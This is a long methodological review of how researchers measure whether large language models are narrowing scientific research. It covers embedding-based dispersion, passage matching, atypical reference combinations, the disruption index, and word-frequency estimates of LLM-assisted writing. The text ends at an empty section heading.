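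The study classifies papers by whether they use AI methods and does not record whether a chatbot helped come up with the idea. A geologist who got an idea from ChatGPT and tested it with conventional methods counts as a non-AI author, while one who trained a simple classifier in 2005 counts as an AI author. About 88% of the papers date from before 2023, and the most common AI methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are much older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in the 4.8 million papers published since 2023, a result they call preliminary, but a recent paper can use an AI method without getting its question from a language model. The study also compares AI papers with non-AI papers, so if chatbots narrowed both groups equally, the gap between them would not change.

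### A field's radius over time

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, followed whole fields from year to year. They embedded 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, again with SPECTER 2.0, and defined a field's radius as its papers' mean distance from its centre. The mean is better than the largest distance for detecting a change in the bulk of the work. They also tracked how far the centre moved from its 2010 position.

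After ChatGPT's release, the centre moved away faster, especially in medicine. The radius in medicine first grew and then contracted. Bao and colleagues attribute both changes to language models. Social science uses AI less and its centre moved less, which fits this explanation. But the two fields also differ in other ways. Medicine, for example, was turning away from pandemic research in those years, which would move its centre and could change its radius in either direction. A growing share of papers about AI would also move the centre, whether or not their authors used a chatbot to choose the subject.

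### Passages that resemble recent work

Recent studies of semantic novelty, including the one on information systems journals, have mostly compared titles and abstracts. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, instead compared passages from the full texts of more than 26,000 papers. They searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for eight subjects, from astrophysics to psychology. For each subject and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. Because the comparison pool stayed the same size, growth in the number of published papers did not in itself make a match more likely for later papers.

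One study divided papers into overlapping 160-word passages and embedded each one. Two passages matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.84 and they shared at least six specific terms. The study excluded pairs that had five consecutive words in common or were by the same author, so the matches are mostly similar accounts in different words. The outcome is the percentage of a paper's text that lies in a matched passage.

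This percentage averaged 0.432% from 2015 to 2020 and roughly tripled to 1.343% in 2025. The rise came mainly from more papers having at least one match. A quarter of papers had one by 2025, while the matched share within such papers changed little. Nearly 99% of the average paper still had no match, but the pool of 3,000 papers is only a small part of the recent literature, and a larger pool would produce more matches.

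The rise began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel fitted a flat line followed by a steady increase, trying every starting year for the increase from 2018 to 2023, and 2021 fitted best. Their average for 2021–2025, 0.976%, is almost exactly what a straight line from the earlier level to the 2025 level would give. On such a line, two-fifths of the increase would have happened by 2022. The true share may be lower, since they place the largest increase in the years when LLM-assisted writing spread quickly. They suggest that electronic access and disciplinary norms were already making papers more alike and that language models sped this up. The pandemic may have contributed at the start, because it gave several of these fields a common subject, but it is less likely to explain why the rise continued to 2025.

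Several checks make a simple measurement error unlikely. On artificial test pairs, 99.6% of the matches the method found were correct, though it missed about a fifth of the true matches. The rise persisted when Doron-Arad and Mossel adjusted for paper length and the mix of publishers, removed passages about technical methods, and matched recent papers to earlier ones with similar titles. The matched share also rose in a second database, Europe PMC, from 1.556% to 2.972% across three subjects. The two samples had very few papers in common.

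The fixed pool may not fully remove the effect of growth. CORE ranks search results by relevance, and Doron-Arad and Mossel took the first 600 suitable papers for each earlier year. When more papers exist, the first 600 may fit the search term more closely and so be more alike. The increase appeared in both the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of the 300 papers in every subject except astrophysics, but all 300 came from the top of the ranking. A random sample would show whether the ranking contributed to the increase.

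Doron-Arad and Mossel then examined whether the matched passages expressed the same ideas. One language model summarised each passage separately in at most 20 words, and another compared the two summaries without access to the original text. The second model classified 614 of the 9,943 substantive matches as the same idea. Of these, 155 were from the six years up to 2020 and 459 were from the five years after, so the average yearly number rose 3.55-fold.

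The text filter weakens this as evidence of converging ideas, because the models examined only pairs that had already passed it. Two papers from 2016 that made the same point in very different words would not have passed. If authors now phrase things more alike, more pairs that share an idea pass, and the count of shared ideas rises even if authors repeat each other's ideas no more often than before. The number of matched pairs of papers grew about 4.5-fold from 2015 to 2025, while the number of same-idea passages grew 5.4-fold from the 2015–2020 average to 2025. Most of the increase in same-idea passages could therefore come from the increase in matched pairs.

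### Shared wording and separate ideas

Every measure in embedding space has the same problem, because an embedding reflects phrasing as well as subject. If many authors polish their drafts with the same few models, their papers could move closer together without their ideas becoming more similar.

Papers with more LLM-edited text tend to have closer neighbours. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) measured the distance from each computer-science abstract on arXiv to its nearest neighbour. By September 2024, LLMs had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts with the closer neighbours, and 18.7% in the other half. LLM editing may have made the abstracts more similar, or researchers in crowded areas may use LLMs more, in which case the abstracts would have been close anyway.

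Experiments on existing texts can separate these explanations, because the ideas are already fixed when the editing begins. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and three language models then revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther and in a common direction, into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

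Some of those revisions also changed the meaning. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to edit the grammar, a model added that this would hold only until the cars could be introduced efficiently. Changes in wording therefore can't be fully separated from changes in ideas, since a model may make both in the same edit. In a separate experiment with 100 participants, the spread of the essays depended on how people used the model. Essays by people who used it mainly for information or advice were about as spread out as essays written without one, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster.

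A high cosine similarity between a text and its rewritten version is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated texts are in the same embedding model. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when language models rewrote texts from several sources, 87% of the similarities between original and rewritten versions were above 0.95. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32 between embeddings of length 1. If two unrelated texts typically had a similarity of 0.75, they would be 0.71 apart, and a rewrite with a similarity of 0.95 would have moved the text nearly half that distance.

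The effect on dispersion also depends on how many authors use a model. If editing moved every paper by the same amount in the same direction, the centroid would move with them and all the distances would stay the same. If only some papers move, the field temporarily splits into two groups. Let a be the share of edited papers, V₀ and V₁ the mean squared distances of unedited and edited papers from their own group's centre, and s the distance between the two centres. The mean squared distance to the centroid of the whole field is then

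V = (1 − a)V₀ + aV₁ + a(1 − a)s²

Suppose V₀ is 1, s² is 0.5, and editing makes papers more alike, so that V₁ is 0.8. As editing spreads, V rises from 1 to 1.04 when a quarter of the papers are edited, then falls to 1.025 at half, 0.94 at three-quarters and 0.8 when all are edited. The spread of a single writing style can therefore make a field appear to broaden and then narrow, even if nobody changes what they study. Bao and colleagues found broadening followed by narrowing in medicine. Editing may not be the cause there, but the shape of the curve does not distinguish editing from a change in ideas.

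Doron-Arad and Mossel's controls rule out some versions of the wording explanation. In bioinformatics, randomly chosen passages from the same year did not become more likely to exceed the similarity threshold, as they probably would have if all texts were converging on a common style. The rise also appeared when Doron-Arad and Mossel used only sources exactly five years old. For papers from 2025, those sources date from 2020, when no chatbot could have edited them. Resemblance between two LLM-edited passages therefore cannot explain the whole increase. A model could still have moved the newer passage towards conventional phrasing learned from older literature.

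In another control, bioinformatics papers had almost no matches with papers on climate change. This result is less informative than it looks, because the matching rule requires shared specific terms, and papers on such different subjects have few of those even if their styles are similar.

### The rewriting check

To estimate the effect of wording directly, researchers can have a language model polish abstracts from before 2022 and measure how much their dispersion falls. The underlying research stays the same, so the fall estimates the effect of editing alone. If the field's actual dispersion fell by 4% and polishing lowers it by 1%, wording could account for about a quarter of the change. If polishing lowers it by the full 4%, the field's fall in dispersion is no evidence that its research questions converged.

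*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports the closest existing experiment. ChatGPT polished 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020, and the vocabulary became more sophisticated while the sentence structure became simpler. The language changed in the same direction with other models, prompts and samples. Differences between groups of authors largely persisted despite this common shift. These results concern vocabulary and syntax, and the effect on distances between embeddings could be larger or smaller.

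*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether abstracts from different periods still showed traces of their authors' native languages after an LLM had rewritten them. The traces weakened more after rewriting than they had between periods. The paper treats the rewriting result as an upper bound on the effect of LLM use in practice, because not all authors use a model and those who do seldom have it rewrite a whole abstract.

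Polishing every abstract does not give a reliable upper bound on the size of the change in dispersion, because partial LLM use can raise dispersion even when complete use lowers it. An analyst should also polish a random quarter, half and three-quarters of the abstracts, and compare the field with the version closest to its estimated LLM use. Using several models and light instructions such as "correct the grammar" would also make the check more realistic. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the earlier papers should stay unpolished when the comparison concerns 2023, because nearly all of them were written without a chatbot.

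This kind of check can overestimate the effect of wording if the model changes the content of an abstract, as happened with some of the student essays. The analyst should therefore have people read a sample of the pairs and exclude those in which the finding or the degree of certainty has changed. The check can also underestimate the effect, because researchers who read a lot of LLM prose may begin to write like it without using a model.

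Removing style from the embeddings would be simpler, but it is difficult. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split embeddings into content and style parts, which did not work very well because the "style" part was mostly the sentence's grammatical structure. In one example, a headline about West Australians boasting of their lettuce became one about savagery against vegetarians. A better method may be possible, since *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) cites earlier work in which controlling for content during training improved the separation of style from topic. For now, the rewriting check is more practical because it works with any embedding model and doesn't require a definition of style.

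### Comparing claims instead of prose

An analyst can also reduce each paper to its main claims before comparing it with others. Gusev (2026) did this for peer reviews in *Twice-Told Critiques*. A language model read each review and listed every problem the review raised, with a quotation and a one-sentence paraphrase. The model then received only these lists and grouped the claims that described the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises four problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 25%.

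At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Each reviewer raised about as many problems as before, but a third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the other two had not, down from 6.12. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited also overlapped more than unflagged pairs for the same paper, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 in 2026–2027.

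Gusev then tested the effect of wording by rewriting reviews from before 2023. Polishing the language of two reviews per paper raised the measured overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline of their content raised it by 0.9. Wording could therefore explain less than a third of the gap between flagged and unflagged pairs. This suggests that comparing claims removes much of the influence of style, although the flagged reviewers may have differed from the others in more than their use of a model.

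The same approach could work for papers if a model wrote one sentence each for the question, the method and the main finding. Convergence in topics, methods and conclusions could then be measured separately. The same model should process all the years, as with topic labels, and summarise each paper separately, as in Doron-Arad and Mossel's analysis. Unlike in their analysis, the papers should not first have to pass a test of similar wording. A set of 1,000 papers has 499,500 pairs, which may be too many for a language model to compare, but a random sample of pairs would be enough to estimate the average.

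During extraction, a model may describe an unusual idea in familiar terms, which will distort the trend if it happens more often for some years than for others. When four models processed the same set of Gusev's reviews, the average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, but overlap rose from 2026 to 2027 with all four. The direction of a change is therefore more reliable than the measured level of overlap.

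Counting a single type of claim is easier. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to find sentences in abstracts that report no effect or no difference. The share of abstracts without any such sentence had been declining before ChatGPT, then rose in medicine and social science. Researchers may be testing or publishing fewer null hypotheses, or language models may be leaving null results out when they shorten an abstract, while the results remain in the paper. Repeating the count on full texts would help distinguish these explanations.

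## Citation patterns: unusual reference combinations and disruption

A language model can reword every sentence of a paper without changing its reference list, so rewording affects citation measures much less than it affects embeddings. Citations also show which earlier work the authors connected with their own. Analysts either measure how unusual a paper's combination of references is or check whether later papers that cite it also cite the older work it built on.

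### From reference pairs to z-scores

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They listed every pair of references in each paper. A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs. They then replaced each reference with the journal it came from and counted how often each pair of journals occurred in each year's papers.

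The counts mean little by themselves, because two large journals will often land in the same reference list by chance. To estimate how often, Uzzi and colleagues had a program swap citations between papers at random. Every paper kept its number of references and its number of citations, and the spread of both over the years, but the choice of what to cite became random. Repeating the shuffle gave an expected count for each pair of journals and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much the count varies from one shuffle to the next. The pair's z-score is

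z = (observed count − expected count) / σ

A pair of journals with a z-score below zero is an atypical combination. In 1980, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, so authors cited them together far more often than expected by chance. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

Uzzi and colleagues reduced each paper's z-scores, one per pair, to two numbers. The median describes the bulk of the reference list, and the 10th percentile, the value below which the lowest tenth of the scores fall, describes its most unusual part. In the 1990s, only 2.67% of papers had a median below zero, but 40.7% had a 10th percentile below zero, a property Uzzi and colleagues call tail novelty.

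A few references can decide whether a paper has tail novelty. Suppose 18 of a paper's 20 references come from one field and 2 from a distant one, and only the pairs that join the two fields are atypical. Those 36 pairs (2 × 18) make up 19% of the paper's 190 reference pairs, so the 10th percentile falls among them and the paper has tail novelty. With only one distant reference, the share would be exactly 10%, which is borderline.

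The main result is that papers with a mainstream reference list and a few unusual additions were the most likely to be "hits", the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years. Among papers with a highly conventional median and tail novelty, 9.11% were hits, compared with 5.82% of conventional papers without tail novelty, 5.33% of papers with tail novelty but a less conventional median, and 2.05% of papers with neither.

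Tail novelty was also more common in papers by three or more authors (49.7%) than in single-author papers (36.1%). If AI assistants let people work with fewer co-authors, the overall rate of tail novelty could fall for that reason alone, so an analyst should compare teams of the same size.

The z-scores themselves are unsuitable for measuring trends because they grow with the literature. Suppose chance would produce 100 co-occurrences of two journals and the papers contain 200. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their expected value, here 10, so z is about 10. If the literature grows tenfold and authors keep the same citing habits, the expected count is 1,000, the observed count is 2,000 and z is about 32. Growth alone may explain why the median z-score of the typical paper rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s. Growth seldom changes a score's sign, so the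 share of papers with tail novelty is a safer indicator.

Lee, Walsh and Wang (2015) avoid the problem by dividing the observed count by the expected one:

Commonness = Nᵢⱼ N / (Nᵢ Nⱼ)

Here Nᵢⱼ is the number of reference pairs that join journals i and j, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the total number of pairs. In the example, the commonness is 2 both before and after the growth. A paper's score is the negative logarithm of its 10th-percentile commonness, so a higher score means a more unusual combination.

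### Novelty, interdisciplinarity and the choice of baseline

Expert judgements give this version of the measure some support. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 23,206 biomedical papers with the tags specialists had given them on F1000Prime, a recommendation service. Papers scoring one standard deviation higher had 59% more tags for a new drug target, 29% more for a technical advance, 7% more for a new finding, and 13% fewer for confirming earlier work.

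The score nevertheless explained very little of the variation between papers, with a pseudo-R² below 3% for every tag. It can be informative when averaged over thousands of papers, but it is a poor guide to any single one. Papers that specialists tagged as controversial for challenging established views had lower scores than others. A paper may overturn a field's beliefs while citing the field's usual literature.

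In physics, the measure looks more like an indicator of interdisciplinary work. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, examined 230,854 articles in journals of the American Physical Society and found that the measure overlapped heavily with standard measures of interdisciplinarity. It also failed to pick out some articles that had led to Nobel Prizes. They note that giant magnetoresistance, which won the 2007 prize, came out of a single area of physics, whereas the laser spectroscopy behind the 2005 prize drew on several disciplines. The overlap is less of a defect for research on convergence than for research on novelty, since citing several disciplines is a form of breadth, though it is the breadth of a single paper rather than of the field.

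The random baseline is also a problem, because shuffling citations across all of science can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology. Compared with that baseline, nearly any two physics journals look like a conventional pair. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) found one reference to genetics and heredity in a set of applied-physics papers, and 1,496 after such a shuffle.

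Bradley and colleagues then shuffled citations only within each field, which matched real citation habits better. The pattern that had seemed universal no longer held in every field. Tail novelty was associated with high citation counts in applied physics but not in immunology or metabolism research.

In a 2014 study by Boyack and Klavans, three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. A journal is a crude label for an article's subject, because two articles on the same protein can appear in different journals, one general and one specialist.

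A within-field baseline is the better choice for studying one field, but it can hide convergence. The shuffle preserves the number of citations each paper, and so each journal, receives. If everyone in a field starts citing the same few journals, those journals also become more common in the shuffled lists. Expected and observed counts rise together, and the z-scores may not change. An analyst can instead use a baseline from an earlier period, such as 2015 to 2020, though it would omit journals founded since then.

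### First-time pairs

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) proposed counting only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two journals' citation profiles, so a pair of dissimilar journals counts for more. A paper with two new pairs, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.9, scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Most papers have no new pairs and score zero.

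This variant did badly in both tests. Bornmann and colleagues found that papers with higher scores had slightly fewer tags for new findings, and Fontana and colleagues found that the score depended mostly on the structure of the citation network. In their example, the first paper to cite both *Science* and *Research Policy* gets credit for a new combination, but later papers that cite both do not, whatever the articles are about. A new journal has the opposite effect, because every pair that includes it is new at first. A field that is quickly gaining journals could therefore appear to be exploring new subjects when its subjects haven't changed.

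The measure is also slow. In the version that Bornmann and colleagues tested, a new pair of journals counts only if another paper cites both within the next three years, so a paper from 2025 has no final score until 2028.

### Papers that use AI methods

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared 697,551 papers that used AI as a research method with 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. They measured unusual reference combinations with the score by Lee and colleagues, and adjusted for field, year, team size and the number of references. The AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth of their field. The difference was largest, 19.1 points, for papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem in their own discipline.

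Papers that cited an unusual mixture of references did not introduce new concepts to the same extent. Ding and colleagues also counted papers that introduced a phrase later papers adopted. Papers that applied an existing model were only 2.3 points more likely to introduce such a phrase than papers without AI, while those that adapted a model to their problem were 10.2 points more likely.

These results are compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers have a smaller extent in embedding space, because atypicality is scored for each paper separately and can rise while a field converges. A geologist who trains a neural network will probably cite computer-science conferences alongside geology journals, an unusual mixture whatever the question. Suppose ten geologists each combine their subject with a different distant discipline, and later all ten combine it with machine learning.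 If the combinations are equally rare in the literature as a whole, the ten scores stay the same, although the number of outside disciplines has dropped from ten to one.

Like Hao and colleagues' study, this one covers all kinds of machine learning and provides little evidence about chatbots.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, depends on what later authors cite. The analyst takes a focal paper and collects every later paper that cites it or any of its references within a fixed period, often five years. Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. Then

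CD = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If 10 later papers cite only the focal paper, 6 cite it together with its references and 4 cite only the references, the disruption score is (10 − 6) / 20 = 0.2. A score of 1 means later authors cite the focal paper but no longer cite its references. A score of −1 means they always cite it with its references, as one more step in an existing line of work.

The length of the reference list strongly affects the score. Suppose the focal paper had also cited a famous work that 980 other papers cite. Nₖ would rise from 4 to 984 and the score would fall from 0.2 to 4/1,000, or 0.004, even though the paper's influence had not changed.

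Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rearrange the formula to show the general problem:

CD = [(Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)] / [1 + Nₖ / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)]

The upper part lies between −1 and 1, but the lower part has no maximum. In the example they are 0.25 and 1.25. As reference lists get longer, Nₖ grows and the score approaches zero, from above for disruptive papers and from below for consolidating ones. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Using 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, Petersen and colleagues estimated that going from 5 to 50 references lowers the score by about 0.06, a large change for an index whose values are mostly close to zero.

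Some analysts leave out Nₖ, which gives what is often called the simplified CD index. This removes the famous-reference problem, but longer reference lists still lower the score. If any paper citing the focal paper has an independent 2% chance of also citing each of the focal paper's r references, the probability that it cites none of them is 0.98^r, and the expected simplified score is 2 × 0.98^r − 1. That gives 0.63 for a paper with 10 references, 0.09 for one with 30 and −0.27 for one with 50. The same kind of contribution can therefore look disruptive or consolidating depending on how many references it lists.

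### A disputed decline

Much of the argument about the index goes back to a *Nature* article by Park, Leahey and Funk (2023). Its preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reported that average five-year scores had fallen across fields for both papers and patents. Scores fell fastest in the early decades, and patent scores seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005.

Longer reference lists would produce such a fall even if science had not changed, and missing data could too. If a database has no references for an old paper, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are most common in the early years, when the decline was steepest. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) describes a reanalysis by Holst and colleagues in which hardly any trend remained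 after correcting for these records. The paper also presents an analysis of 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, in which disruption rose slightly from 2005 onwards after adjusting for longer reference lists.

Park and colleagues had anticipated the effect of longer reference lists. In one check, they subtracted the number of a paper's references from Nₖ before computing the score. Petersen and colleagues answer that this correction is far too small, and simple arithmetic supports them. A paper with 30 references, one of them famous, might have an Nₖ of 5,000, and subtracting 30 leaves 4,970. Park and colleagues also ran a check with randomly rewired citation networks, but the rewiring kept every reference list at its original length, so it could not remove a bias caused by length.

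*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the reply to Holst and colleagues, is stronger. It points out that their corrected models still show a statistically significant decline for papers and patents in every specification. With millions of papers, even a negligible yearly change is statistically significant, so this is consistent with the finding that hardly any trend remained. The dispute is then whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter.

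*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists dozens of studies on the question. In one of them, He and colleagues (2024) found that the average disruption score of patents had fallen by between 79.2% and 99.6%, depending on the field. The declines are this large partly because the index approaches zero as citations multiply, which pushes the percentage decline towards 100%. Kedrick and colleagues (2024) offer more persuasive evidence because their method relies less on reference lists. They tracked how quickly the central concepts of physics and the social sciences change, and found that this turnover had declined by about 16%. There may have been a real slowdown, though probably a much smaller one than the raw disruption scores suggest.

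The dispute matters for measuring the effect of language models because any change after 2022 has to be compared with the earlier trend. That trend falls, stays flat or rises slightly, depending on the correction.

### Disruption and LLM-assisted writing since 2023

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, provide the most direct evidence on citations and chatbots. They linked about two million full-text papers from 2021 to 2024, mostly biomedical, to their citations and estimated each paper's LLM use. The outcomes they studied were the simplified CD index, the entropy of a paper's references across 26 fields, and the HHI of the same references. They compared each author's work in the same field across years to exclude stable differences between people.

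The table shows their estimates based on citations in the first 18 months after publication. Each figure is the difference in the outcome associated with going from no LLM text to all LLM text.

| Year | Disruption | Entropy of references | HHI of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 | −0.561 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 | −0.539 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 | −0.328 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 | −0.207 |

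In 2021, more LLM-like text was associated with less disruption, but from 2023 it was associated with more. A 2024 paper with estimated LLM use 0.2 higher would have a disruption score about 0.07 higher. Over the same years, the association between LLM-like text and a wide range of references weakened by almost two-thirds. Yan and Ni suggest that the models may help authors recombine literature close to their own subject without leading them to draw on more distant work.

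All four figures in the entropy column are positive, so they don't show a narrowing. Even in 2024, papers with more LLM text drew on a wider range of fields than papers with less. Yan and Ni say this clearly in their main text, though the heading of one supplementary table includes the phrase "Decline in cross-field recombination".

The estimate could have fallen without any change in how widely people cite. Suppose average estimated LLM use was 0.05 in 2021, as Zheng and colleagues found for biomedical papers, and 0.14 in 2024. The average paper's references would then have had higher entropy than those of a paper with no LLM-like text, by 0.05 × 1.277 = 0.064 in 2021 and 0.14 × 0.455 = 0.064 in 2024. The gap is the same in both years, but in 2024 it is divided by a larger difference in LLM use, so the estimate per unit of use is smaller.

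The meaning of the measure has also changed. In 2021 hardly anyone could have written a biomedical paper with a chatbot, so the figure of 1.277 mostly reflects human prose that happened to resemble LLM text. The figure of 0.455 reflects a mixture of such prose and actual LLM use.

The study also could not have detected a narrowing that affected everyone equally, because Yan and Ni removed any change common to all authors in a given year, which they had to do to isolate the link with LLM use. And because they calculated entropy separately for each paper's references, a field in which everyone cites the same wide range of work would appear broad.

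The reversal in disruption is robust in these data. It appeared with citation windows of 12, 18 and 24 months, with the full CD index, among first authors alone, and among papers with at least five citations. The last check matters because a paper with a single citation can score only −1 or 1.

The timing of the rise only partly fits ChatGPT as the cause. The estimate rose by 0.439 from 2021 to 2023, and over a third of that (0.163) came between 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain that part. Yan and Ni tested for an earlier trend by analysing 2021 and 2022 separately and found a change of only 0.001. Their test used fewer years than the main model, so the two results need not agree exactly, but the gap between 0.163 and 0.001 is large enough to need an explanation.

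Yan and Ni also did not adjust for the length of reference lists. They argue that because the CD index is built from those lists, adjusting would remove part of the outcome they want to measure. This is reasonable if using a model leads authors to build on different work, but not if it only changes how many references they add. Longer lists would lower the index, so they couldn't explain a positive association between model use and disruption, but shorter lists could.

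A paper with several references that the database can't match would also look more disruptive than it is, as in the dispute over missing data. Unmatched references drop out of the calculation, and no later paper can share them. Language models can produce such references because they sometimes invent sources or garble their details. Counting unmatched references by estimated LLM use would be an easy way to check for this.

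Later authors may also be searching differently. Someone who finds a paper by following another paper's references is likely to cite both, which adds to Nⱼ, while someone who gets the same paper from a chatbot may cite it alone, which adds to Nᵢ. If papers with a lot of LLM text appear in areas where readers also rely on chatbots, those papers' disruption scores would rise even if their contributions were ordinary. The association was positive in all 26 fields, from 0.112 in chemistry to 0.647 in earth and planetary sciences. A general change in citing habits would produce this pattern, but a real effect of AI on research could be just as widespread.

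### Scoring papers from the LLM era

A five-year citation window for a paper from 2023 closes in 2028, so the standard disruption index is not yet available for any paper written with ChatGPT. The shorter windows that Yan and Ni used are long enough to compare papers, but they count citations only from the earliest readers. Lin, Evans and Wu found that atypical papers are nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science, but that this takes ten years or longer. A high score after 18 months may therefore have little to do with disruption in the usual sense.

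Waiting until 2028 will not fully solve the problem, because the scores of older papers also depend on recent reference lists. The window for a paper from 2020 ran until 2025, and many of the researchers who cited it in the last three of those years had a chatbot. In the example with a score of 0.2, suppose that 3 of the 10 papers citing only the focal paper had used an AI search tool that added one of the focal paper's references to their lists. Nᵢ would be 7 and Nⱼ would be 9, and the score would be −0.1. With a five-year window, only papers from 2017 or earlier have scores that ChatGPT cannot have affected. A clean comparison would therefore be between papers from 2017 and 2023, but much else changed in those six years.

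Atypical combinations can be measured as soon as a paper appears, which makes them more practical for recent work, but AI-assisted literature search affects them even more directly. In the paper with 18 references from its own field and 2 from a distant one, 19% of the reference pairs are atypical. If the author asks a model for further reading and adds 20 well-known works from the home field, 76 of the 780 pairs (2 × 38) are atypical, or 9.7%, and the paper loses its tail novelty although the research is identical. Conversely, if a model adds two distant works to a list of 20 mainstream ones, 40 of the 231 pairs are atypical, or 17%, and a conventional paper gains tail novelty.

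This concern is realistic because Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists have grown recently. Analysts could draw the same number of references from every paper before computing either measure. That would remove the effect of length but not the dilution, because 20 references drawn from the padded list would include on average one distant work instead of two. If analysts have the full texts, they could instead give more weight to references that the authors discuss at length than to those that appear once in a string of citations.

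Pooling a field's references would detect convergence more directly than scoring its papers one by one. If ten papers each cite three works, the effective number of cited works is 30 when no work appears on two lists and 3 when the lists are identical, however unusual each list is. A model that recommends the same classics to everyone should lower this number. Researchers could use the same calculation to compare what LLM adopters and others cite, and could apply it to forum posts by using links instead of references.

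The small-sample bias of entropy would be severe here, because a field cites thousands of different works and most of them only a few times. Each year's calculation should therefore use the same number of references. A fall in the entropy of the pooled references would still not be enough to show that the research itself had converged, since authors may add a model's suggestions after the research is finished. Comparing all references with those in the methods section would help, because authors are less likely to add a source there that they did not use.

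## Comparisons of researchers who use AI with those who do not

If language models are making research converge, researchers who use them should converge more than researchers who don't. Comparing the two groups also controls for anything that affects both equally, such as a pandemic or a new journal format. But analysts seldom know who uses a model, so they usually infer use from the wording of papers.

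### Estimating LLM use from word frequencies

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, examined 1,121,912 papers with a method that several later studies have adopted. The method treats new text as a mixture of human-written and model-written sentences. An analyst records the share of sentences that contain each word in abstracts from before ChatGPT, then does the same for versions of those abstracts rewritten by a language model. Both versions describe the same research, so the differences in these shares come mostly from style.

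Suppose "crucial" occurs in 2% of the human sentences and 10% of the model's. If it occurs in 4% of the sentences in a new collection, an estimated (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%, of them came from a model. A single word can become popular for other reasons, so the method combines many. It uses the two sets of frequencies to calculate how probable each new sentence x would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a model had, Q(x). Estimated LLM use is the share α that maximises

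Σ ln[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the new sentences.

The method works best on large collections, but comparing researchers requires classifying each paper. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1, which corresponds to one sentence in ten. They chose this threshold because abstracts above it became more common after 2022, while those below it became rarer.

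Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated LLM use from word counts, without having a model rewrite any text. They counted how many papers contained telltale words and extended the 2018–2022 trend to predict the number without LLMs. By December 2025, "these" was predicted to appear in 33% of abstracts but appeared in 50%. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts must have been LLM-edited. With a larger set of words, nearly every LLM-edited paper contains at least one of them, so this minimum comes close to the true share. The minimum for full papers reached 89% in December 2025.

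The average of 0.19 that Zheng and colleagues found for 2025 is a share of text, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of papers with any LLM editing, which was 77% for 2025 as a whole. Both figures would be right if three-quarters of papers had LLM edits in a quarter of their text. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that in 2024, about 730,000 more papers than expected, or 12% of global output, contained at least two of eight telltale words. This is a minimum for the number of LLM-edited papers, since many contain fewer than two of the words.

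### Errors in the estimates

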